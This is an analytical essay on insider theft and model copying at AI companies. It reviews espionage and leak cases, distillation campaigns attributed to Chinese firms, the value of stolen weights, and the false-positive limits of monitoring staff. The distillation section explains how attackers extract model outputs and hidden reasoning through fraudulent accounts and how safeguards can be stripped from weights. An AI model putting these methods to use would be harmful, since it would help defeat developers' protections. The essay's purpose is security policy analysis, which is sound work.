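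They have not accused him of taking model weights either. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, but this was before the public allegations about photographs and Dropbox, so the statement may not settle what those files contained. A microphone behind a television, however, could pick up research ideas and business plans but could not copy terabytes of weights. The case is therefore mainly evidence about the security of insights. It also gives some support to people who want better physical searches, since somebody found this device by examining a room.

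### Google's chip and data-centre files

A jury has decided the best-documented case of an employee stealing AI technology. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the design of Google's specialised AI chips, the computers built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

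While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, writing that he would help China build computing infrastructure that met international standards. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

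The economic espionage verdict establishes only a limited link to the Chinese state. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that Beijing recruited, paid or directed him. His main plan seems to have been to build a business that the state would support. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he made the relevant contacts about three years later.

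Google's monitoring missed Ding's main uploads for over a year, partly because he disguised the copying, but in December 2023 it detected him uploading more files from China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google apparently accepted this. Later that month, it learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads.

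Google also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an American office while he was in China, so building records wrongly showed him at work. To detect his absence, an insider-risk programme would have needed to check badge data against other information and notice the contradiction.

The files' value to China is much harder to establish than their contents. They contained no model weights, and a company would still have needed factories able to make comparable chips. But this was a serious theft of AI technology, because designs and orchestration software can save years of trial and error.

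### Files that left with xAI's engineers

A thief may have no foreign connection. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleged that he had recently sold about $7 million of its shares and that he admitted taking files when the company questioned him. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

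In its complaint, xAI said that it discovered the copying on August 11, about two weeks after it happened, in a routine review of security software logs. If so, narrow monitoring worked fairly well. The logs recorded file transfers, so nobody needed to read Li's messages or investigate his friends. But xAI learned of the copying too late to prevent it and could only ask a court to limit the damage.

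The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring staff to obtain trade secrets. The complaint covered several employees who had left xAI, including another engineer who had allegedly copied source code. OpenAI denied the accusations. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI, but she allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

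The judge was deciding whether xAI had a case against its former employees' new or prospective employer, so the dismissal did not clear the employees themselves. It does illustrate how counting every accusation in a commercial dispute can inflate the number of supposed thefts. Engineers who change jobs inevitably take knowledge with them, and companies have an incentive to describe as much of it as possible as a trade secret, so copied files are stronger evidence of theft than a move to a rival.

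### Saudi agents at Twitter

The strongest evidence that a government has recruited people inside a technology company comes from Twitter rather than an AI company. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer there. In 2019 prosecutors charged both with secretly working for Saudi Arabia. They alleged that in 2015 Alzabarah had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, including those of critics of the Saudi government, although his job did not require it.

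Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. In August 2022, a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering and other offences, and a judge later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. His later appeal to the Supreme Court concerned only where prosecutors could try him for falsifying a record. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and never stood trial, so the charges against him remain allegations.

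Twitter learned of the operation from Western intelligence officials, who warned the company in late 2015 that Saudi agents were cultivating Alzabarah, The New York Times reported in 2018. His searches had been logged, and investigators later used the log to count the accounts, but apparently nobody at Twitter had acted on it. A rule preventing engineers from opening users' data without a work-related reason might have stopped much of the damage without wider surveillance.

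This history helps explain why American prosecutors took Alfozan's Saudi contacts seriously, but it is not evidence that he did the same thing. It also gives AI companies some reason to worry about countries other than China. Twitter's insiders took personal information that let a government identify its critics, and an AI company may hold similarly revealing records of what people ask its models.

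### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI and the Nvidia affair

People often cite a 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal forum in arguments about insiders, though it is not known to involve an employee stealing technology. In July 2024 The New York Times revealed the break-in and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and that executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI.

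The break-in still matters to the debate because the hacker could read what staff could read. Smaller, better-separated discussion groups would have reduced the loss to either a hacker or a disloyal employee, but vetting staff would not have stopped this hacker, who never worked for OpenAI. After the break-in, Aschenbrenner, then still at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

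Allegations of a Chinese spy plot targeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became public in October 2026. American officials had been investigating whether Alice Huang, an executive at a Singapore-based data-centre company, was steering Nvidia's AI chips to China. They concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and surveillance showed that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. These claims come from a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026).

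The officials' conclusion is an intelligence judgement that no court has tested. Gooding writes in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* that Jensen Huang's testimony to Congress in early December suggested he knew little about the possible security problem. An anonymous newsletter, The Spy Analyst (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA'S $5B SPY SCANDAL* that the spy "stole nothing". That claim is premature, because the newsletter also wrote that Western officials were still trying to find out how much had reached Beijing.

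If the officials are right, the episode shows that monitoring can miss chief executives and people outside the company. Insider-risk teams tend to watch engineers, but a chief executive knows more about the company's plans and may be able to exempt himself from its rules. Alice Huang did not work for Nvidia, so its employee vetting would not have covered her. Government surveillance of an outsider exposed the relationship.

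Other recent cases are even less relevant to insider theft. Constantin, for example, mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at the software company Palantir. Such a case can suggest that foreign agents take an interest in technology workers, but a worker who is followed is a potential victim, and it makes little sense to count them as an insider threat.

### Weights that have leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown notices but could not recover the files, and it never publicly identified the person responsible.

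Somebody with permission to download the weights probably leaked them. That person would be an insider under CISA's broad definition, but Meta had deliberately sent the file to many people outside the company, so watching its own employees would not have helped much. The leak is a better argument against sharing confidential files widely than for monitoring employees. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which suggests that it did not regard the first leak as a disaster.

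In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. It performed so well that people suspected it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. He responded fairly mildly, suggesting that the user credit Mistral.

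Mistral had watermarked the copy it gave the customer. A watermark can help trace a leak to the recipient but can't undo it. As with LLaMA, the leak came from a recipient outside the developer, so even perfect surveillance of Mistral's staff would have missed it.

An earlier case is closer to an actual theft from a developer. In October 2022 hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures, and its private image model soon appeared online. NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thieves gained a refined version of something anyone could download. The model was hardly a frontier one in the sense that matters for national security, and the hackers were outsiders.

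### What the cases have in common

The table treats xAI's related lawsuits as one case. It includes the outside break-ins because they often appear in debates about insiders.

| Case | Material | State link | How it came to light | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2014–15 | Users' personal data | Saudi Arabia; proved against Abouammo | Warning from intelligence officials | Abouammo convicted in 2022; Alzabarah in Saudi Arabia |
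| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre files | Intent to benefit China proved | Detection of later uploads, then news of his company and a search of old logs | Ding convicted in January 2026 |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights of an image model | None known | Breach and public leak | No known conviction |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Discussions of AI designs | None, in OpenAI's view | Company discovery; press report in 2024 | No known charges |
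| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights shared with researchers | None known | Public leak | No known charges |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an old model shared with customers | None known | Public leak | No known charges |
| xAI, 2025 | Alleged copying of Grok files and source code | None alleged | Review of file-transfer logs, in Li's case | Civil suits; claims against OpenAI dismissed in February 2026 with leave to amend |
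| OpenAI conference room, 2026 | Alleged recordings of meetings | Saudi contacts alleged; spying not charged | Discovery of the recorder | Alfozan awaiting trial; pleaded not guilty |
| Nvidia, reported 2026 | No theft shown | Chinese link asserted by US officials | Government surveillance | Espionage claim untested in court |

None of the nine cases is a known theft of closed frontier weights. Prosecutors proved a state link in court in two of them. They proved that a Twitter insider was working as a government's agent, but in Ding's case they proved only that he intended to benefit the Chinese state. If that intention does not count as a link, Twitter is the only case with one.

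Monitoring staff clearly helped to uncover two cases, at Google and xAI. In both, the useful records showed people copying company files, though at Google those records were not enough until other information arrived. None of the nine cases is known to have come to light because an employer read private messages or assigned risk scores to staff. The OpenAI recorder would be a third case if the office cameras, which were already running in September, counted as monitoring. Their footage helped to identify a suspect, but it is not known to have led anyone to the recorder.

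Nine cases are far too few to establish a success rate, and they cover quite different crimes. A company that monitors messages also might not reveal that a message first raised its suspicions. Still, the count makes it hard for advocates of close monitoring to point to a public success, while access logs have had at least some.

### Thefts nobody has seen

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice the theft. Google discovered Ding's uploads about 19 months after the first known one, and the public learned of them in March 2024, almost two years after they began. The public learned of the OpenAI forum break-in more than a year after it happened, and of Saudi Arabia's attempt to cultivate a Twitter engineer almost three years after intelligence officials warned the company. Some thefts from 2025 and 2026 could therefore still be undiscovered or undisclosed.

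The known cases may also overrepresent careless thieves. Ding appeared at a public conference as the head of a rival company. Alfozan, if the allegations are true, left a second recorder in a bag at work. A trained spy might avoid such mistakes, so the people who were caught are poor evidence that insiders in general are easy to catch.

Known cases of leaked weights are also biased toward those released publicly. The leaks of LLaMA, the Mistral model and NovelAI's model all became known because somebody put the weights on the internet. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep its copy private and run it on its own machines. The absence of a stolen model from file-sharing sites is decent evidence that nobody has published one, but almost no evidence that private copies don't exist.

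If each theft independently had a 20% chance of becoming public within two years, ten thefts would have about an 11% chance of all remaining hidden for that long. If that chance were 80%, even two thefts would have only a 4% chance of both remaining hidden. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a clean public record is reassuring only to someone who already believes that thefts usually become public.

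Companies may discover a theft and keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. Disclosure can embarrass them, alarm investors and warn a suspect. The law does not always require it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report theft of weights when it results in death or injury, so it would not cover a theft with no immediate victims. Companies with publicly traded shares, which have included Anthropic since November 2026, must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. Under that rule, Anthropic would have to disclose a theft only if its managers found it and judged it material.

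Governments hold back information too, sometimes to protect an investigation or a source. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives complain that the help is often one-sided. If officials don't share what they know, a company may not learn that one of its employees is under suspicion.

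None of this is evidence that many hidden thefts have happened. Secrecy makes Mahmood's claim that states regularly steal frontier weights as hard to confirm as to refute. Any official count would need to separate stolen weights from stolen insights, and confirmed thefts from suspected ones, to avoid the confusion that already surrounds the public cases.

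## Copying through the public service, and how much stolen weights would add

American companies and officials have described in some detail a way to copy a model without stealing its weights. The copier signs up as a customer, asks the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. This matters to the argument about monitoring staff because a stolen weight file is worth less to a rival who can get most of the same abilities from the public service or from models anyone may download.

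### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. It sends many programming tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. This training changes the student's weights, but it doesn't turn them into the teacher's weights, and the two models may have different designs.

If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can also learn how to reach an answer, so companies now hide much of their models' reasoning from customers. The teacher can mark the student's own attempts, and the marks guide further training. Even a small set of examples can be useful. In 2025 academic researchers trained an existing open model on only 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's models, and it became much better at competition mathematics.

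AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about competitors, not all of them Chinese, who distill other companies' models without permission. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. American companies forbid such copying in their terms of use, but Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover it.

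Someone who distils a model gets less than someone who steals its weights. The student model, which is trained on the original model's answers, learns only what the questions bring out, and its size and earlier training limit how much it can learn. The copier needs a fairly good model to start with and chips to train it. The copier can also reach only models that the company offers to customers, and every question passes through the company's servers, where somebody may notice a pattern.

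But distillation doesn't require an employee's help, so a company that wants to catch it has to watch its customers.

### The accusations

Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had systematically distilled its models. Google said the same day that it had seen campaigns using more than 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News.

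Anthropic followed with more detail on February 23, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and found that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

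Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the matter, because it sells Claude and supports export controls on chips. It argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls.

In April the White House made a similar accusation. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction those responsible (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese companies.

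Anthropic's largest accusation is against Alibaba. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic sent a letter to two senators on June 10 accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic would therefore have had trouble recognising such a campaign from any single account.

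On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies listed many of the models each company had allegedly copied from, and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They also said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained this way.

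The agencies wrote that the companies had done this "Likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination, and that awareness was an inference. Knowingly letting a campaign continue is a much weaker charge than ordering it. In February Anthropic had told Fox News that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than the agencies did, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by leaders in Beijing.

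The agencies also advised American companies to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an innocent customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Monitoring customers produces false positives too, although a wrongly flagged customer usually loses less than a wrongly suspected employee.

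### China's denial, and how much distillation explains

China rejects the accusations. On July 27, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that American threats of sanctions "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). After the September advisory, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) pointed out that the ministry had not answered any of the specific claims about the six companies (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). None of the six replied to The Next Web's questions.

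Distillation may well have happened on this scale, but it may explain only part of China's progress. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called this kind of theft "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

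Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they didn't say so.

They also wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on about June 9, 2026, going by the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Anthropic suspended Fable for more than two weeks in between because of the Commerce Department's export rules, so Moonshot had at most about three weeks of access through the public service before Kimi K3's release. That is long enough to gather examples for the last stage of training, when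 developers refine a model's behaviour, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model of that size earlier. It could have copied other American models before then, and the agencies list more than a dozen.

Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own architecture. In a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) argued that the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot had improved it after American companies tightened their defences. The improvement counts against total dependence, but Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The effort began in early July, about three and a half months before K3.1 Pro came out. OpenAI linked part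 of it to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

Distillation probably helped these companies, especially in coding and reasoning, where the reported campaigns concentrated. The claim that it is the core of their work needs better evidence. The best test would be to compare the same model trained with and without the copied answers, but only the Chinese companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the result.

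### What a stolen file would add

A thief with the weights can immediately use all of the model's abilities, including those that nobody thought to ask about. Distilled copies, by contrast, "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Kratsios wrote in the April memo, quoted by Asia Times.

The thief can also strip out the safeguards, but there are other ways to get a model without them. Anthropic expects models distilled without permission to lack most of the original's protections, and anyone can retrain a downloadable model to remove its safeguards. Theft adds a stronger model without safeguards, and how much stronger depends on how far the best downloadable models lag behind.

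Stolen weights are also a good starting point for further training. The thief could adapt the model to uses such as military planning or hacking without first building a comparable one. They could also distil it far more effectively than a customer can, because the weights let them see the model's hidden reasoning and the probability it gives to each possible next word. A student model learns more from these than from the single word a customer sees. The thief can run as many queries as their chips allow, and the developer won't see any of the traffic.

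Stealing weights adds the most over distillation when the public can't use the model. Anthropic made its cybersecurity model Mythos available only to participants in its Project Glasswing programme, according to Engadget, and companies test new models internally before release. A rival can't distil a model it can't query, but an insider may be able to copy the weights. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one (an invented figure), and the best free model is three months behind the public one, a thief gains seven months instead of three. A company therefore has more reason to watch access to its unreleased models than to those it already sells.

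Stolen weights don't include the company's later improvements, so a thief would have to steal again to keep up. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed companies may pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users.

### How quickly weights go out of date

Raschka measured how far models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models that companies sell. For each downloadable model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

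Other measurements give longer gaps:

| Source | How far the best downloadable models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days, or 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Four months on average since January 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 months on private ones |
| Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* | 6–18 months historically |

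Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make a copy look closer to the original than it is. The real lag could be longer than three months, particularly on difficult work that few tests cover. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Even so, the commercial value of most stolen weights should fall quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months. A company that stole Fable 5 in June would have had a leading model that summer, but by November it could have downloaded a better one legally. It might instead have chosen to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, scored 55 on another index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and cost half as much to use (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

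This makes limits on outgoing data more useful than they first appear. At 1 gigabyte a day, even a tenth of a 2-terabyte file takes 200 days to remove. If free models lag by three months, one of similar ability would come out before the thief was halfway through. Delaying a theft by six months may therefore remove most of the weights' value to the thief.

The danger from a model doesn't fade in the same way, because a model that can help someone design a biological weapon can still do so after its developer has released five better ones. But once a free model can give the same help, a stolen one adds little to the danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October report in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Someone who wants that ability doesn't need an insider. A theft does extra harm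 mainly in the months before free models catch up, and those months could be enough for a serious attack.

Better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag. OpenAI reported in November that, in its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Customers can still copy the models' answers. But if distillation is as important as the three agencies believe, blocking it would make Chinese companies fall further behind and give them more to gain from recruiting an insider, which would strengthen the case for protecting weights.

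### Chips to run the model

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, one working copy needs at least 16 high-end AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece, plus some memory to process requests. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, renting 16 costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their best models, which may be larger or smaller.

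A well-funded criminal group could afford to run one copy. A state that wanted to run 1,000 copies, for example to automate research or attack many targets at once, would need at least 16,000 chips and about $560 million a year at the same price. It could do this, but it couldn't use those chips to train its own models at the same time. For a country short of chips, stealing a model saves the cost of training it but doesn't provide the chips needed to use it widely. The shortage also limits distillation, because the copier needs chips to train the student model.

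### When monitoring is worth its cost

Monitoring staff is worthwhile if

**fall in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > full cost of monitoring**

The drawbacks of surveillance include spending on software and analysts, slower research, employees who leave and harm to innocent people. The loss from a theft is the damage it does beyond what the thief could have done anyway by distilling the model, downloading a free one or waiting.

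Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that loss, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose monitoring has a full cost of $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that an insider steals the weights from 5% to 4%. Monitoring would then break even if a theft would cost $5 billion, because 1% of $5 billion is $50 million.

Now suppose the loss is small. A rival steals a model it could have matched three months later with a free one, and the developer loses $300 million in sales. Monitoring would save an average of $3 million a year and cost $50 million. Even if it stopped every theft, it would save only $15 million.

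The answer reverses if a theft could cause a very large loss. If a stolen model has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster costing $10 trillion, the average loss from a theft is $100 billion. The same monitoring then saves $1 billion a year, 20 times its cost.

| Loss from a theft | Yearly saving if the chance falls by 1 percentage point | Yearly saving if it falls by 0.1 points | Fall needed to justify $50 million |
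|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3 million | $300,000 | 16.7 points |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $5 million | 1 point |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | 0.05 points |

Whether monitoring is worth its cost depends mostly on the estimated loss. A company can probably estimate the cost of monitoring to within a factor of two or three, but the two losses in these examples differ more than 300-fold. The larger one also rests on a guess about an event that has never happened. If the chance of disaster is 0.01% instead of 1%, the average loss falls to $1 billion and monitoring is no longer worth its cost. People who fully agree on how well monitoring works can therefore still disagree about whether to do it.

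Monitoring is also worth less if other defences are already in place. Suppose the company first introduces data limits and two-person approval, which cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If monitoring still prevents a fifth of the remaining thefts, it lowers the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, and a theft would have to cost $25 billion to justify it. The benefit is also halved if half of the thieves whom monitoring stops go on to get the same weights by hacking.

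A loss of $100 billion would justify almost any precaution that works at all, so the size of the loss is not a reason to prefer monitoring, though people who expect a catastrophic loss sometimes treat it as one. If technical limits and monitoring each cost $50 million, and the limits prevent three times as many thefts, a company that can afford only one should choose the limits, however bad it expects a theft to be.

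## Whether monitoring catches or deters insiders

The value of monitoring depends on how much it lowers the chance of theft, and nobody has published a measurement of that from an AI company. Researchers have tested detection software mainly on simulated records of fictional companies, and have studied deterrence mainly among people who could cheat or steal for small sums. Because spies are rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent employees than spies.

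### How a detection system works

The simplest monitoring systems follow rules, such as sending an alert when someone copies more than a set number of files or opens a project that isn't theirs. Employees can easily understand why they were flagged, but somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

Other systems score each day by how far an employee's behaviour differs from what is normal for them. The company chooses how high the score must be before an analyst reviews that day. If it lowers this threshold, it catches more thieves but also flags more innocent people.

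Language models can now do some of this work. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) describes a design in which software writes out each day's activity as text. Developers train a model on the days of employees with no recorded misuse, and the model then predicts the text of each new day. A day gets a higher score when the model predicts it less accurately. In other designs, a model reads the records and gives a verdict.

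After an alert, an analyst checks whether the employee had an ordinary reason for the activity, such as a new project or a request from a manager. Angdembay stresses that an alert isn't evidence of misconduct. A day can score highly because it was unusual for that employee, the employee differs from the people whose data trained the model, or the record contains details that are hard to predict.

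Angdembay tested how much the score depends on the person. The simulated records covered each employee's behaviour and a profile that included job details and personality scores. When the score covered both, a day of misuse outranked one of the same person's normal days about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it covered only behaviour, the figure rose to 85%. The profile still had some influence, since the model predicted identical behaviour less accurately after Angdembay swapped in another person's profile. Two people can therefore do the same thing and get different scores. This isn't necessarily unfair, because a login at 3 a.m. means less if the employee works nights.

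It is also hard to explain why a model gave a high score. Researchers look for patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse, then remove them and compare the result with that of a similar change that leaves them in place. Angdembay found that the outcome of this comparison depended heavily on how the researcher defined "similar". In 33 of 34 runs, a fairly small change to that definition removed at least 58% of the measured difference or reversed it. If an employee asks why the software flagged them, one engineer might therefore give a confident answer that another, making equally reasonable choices, would not have given.

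### Why most flags fall on innocent people

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, three of whom are spies. Its detector catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. The table shows the average result for the whole company and for a group of 200 staff with access to the weights, one of whom is a spy.

| | All staff | People with access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 5,000 | 200 |
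| Spies among them | 3 | 1 |
| Spies flagged | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Innocent people flagged | 50 | 2 |
| Total flags | 53 | 3 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 31% |

A detector that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent employees would therefore be wrong about 95% of the people it flags across the whole company, because 1% of the many innocent employees is far more people than 90% of three spies. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent employee in 1,850.

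Monitoring only the smaller group cuts the number of innocent people flagged from 50 to 2, wherever the spies are. The rise in the share of flags that are correct, from 5% to 31%, is less certain. It assumes that a spy is more likely to be in this group than elsewhere, which is plausible if spies try to get access to the weights. If the group had only its proportional share of the spies, still only 5% of flags would be correct. Monitoring only this group would also miss the other two spies, who can't reach the weights but may know valuable algorithmic insights.

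The result depends on the number of spies, which nobody knows. If 0.5% of all staff were compromised, the rate Dean assumed for people with privileged access, the company would have 25 spies and 31% of its flags would be correct. People who believe that spies are common therefore have a reason to expect more from monitoring, but they can't use a detector's long list of suspects as evidence for that belief, because a company with no spies would still get 50 flags.

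### What happens when software scores people every day

The example scores each person once, but many systems score everyone every day. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent people each day, a company with 5,000 staff gets about 50 false alerts a day, or 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. If each takes an analyst an hour to check, the company needs about seven full-time analysts for false alerts alone. Monitoring only the group of 200 would produce about 500 false alerts a year, which one analyst could handle.

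If false alerts were spread randomly, about 92% of innocent employees would be flagged at least once a year. In practice, the alerts would probably fall on fewer people, since someone who works odd hours or has an unusual job may be flagged repeatedly. To keep false alerts to 50 a year across the whole company, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one in 25,000 employee-days.

Daily scoring also gives the company more chances to catch a thief. If a theft takes 20 days and the software has a 10% chance of flagging the thief on any given day, the chance of at least one flag is 88%. This helps when limits on outgoing data force a thief to work slowly. But the analyst has to recognise that flag among thousands of others.

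Software can reduce alerts by requiring several kinds of evidence before it sends one. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) includes a test on simulated company records in which simple rules produced about 80 false alerts a day. Combining evidence about behaviour and sequences of events cut that to about six a day, which is still well over 1,500 a year.

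### The polygraph calculation

Governments faced the same problem with lie detectors. A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and US agencies have used it to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a calculation for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

| Setting of the test | Employees who fail | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
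|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the strict setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. With the lenient setting, almost all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. The committee called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening staff.

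The calculation assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. The committee thought it would be less accurate in real screening. The example of 5,000 staff assumes a much more accurate detector, with an index of about 0.995 under the same simple model.

The same test can be useful when investigators already have good suspects. The National Research Council considered a less accurate polygraph that catches half of the liars. If investigators test only people they already have other reasons to suspect, and half of them are guilty, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If they test everybody and only one in 1,000 is guilty, the chance is 0.4%.

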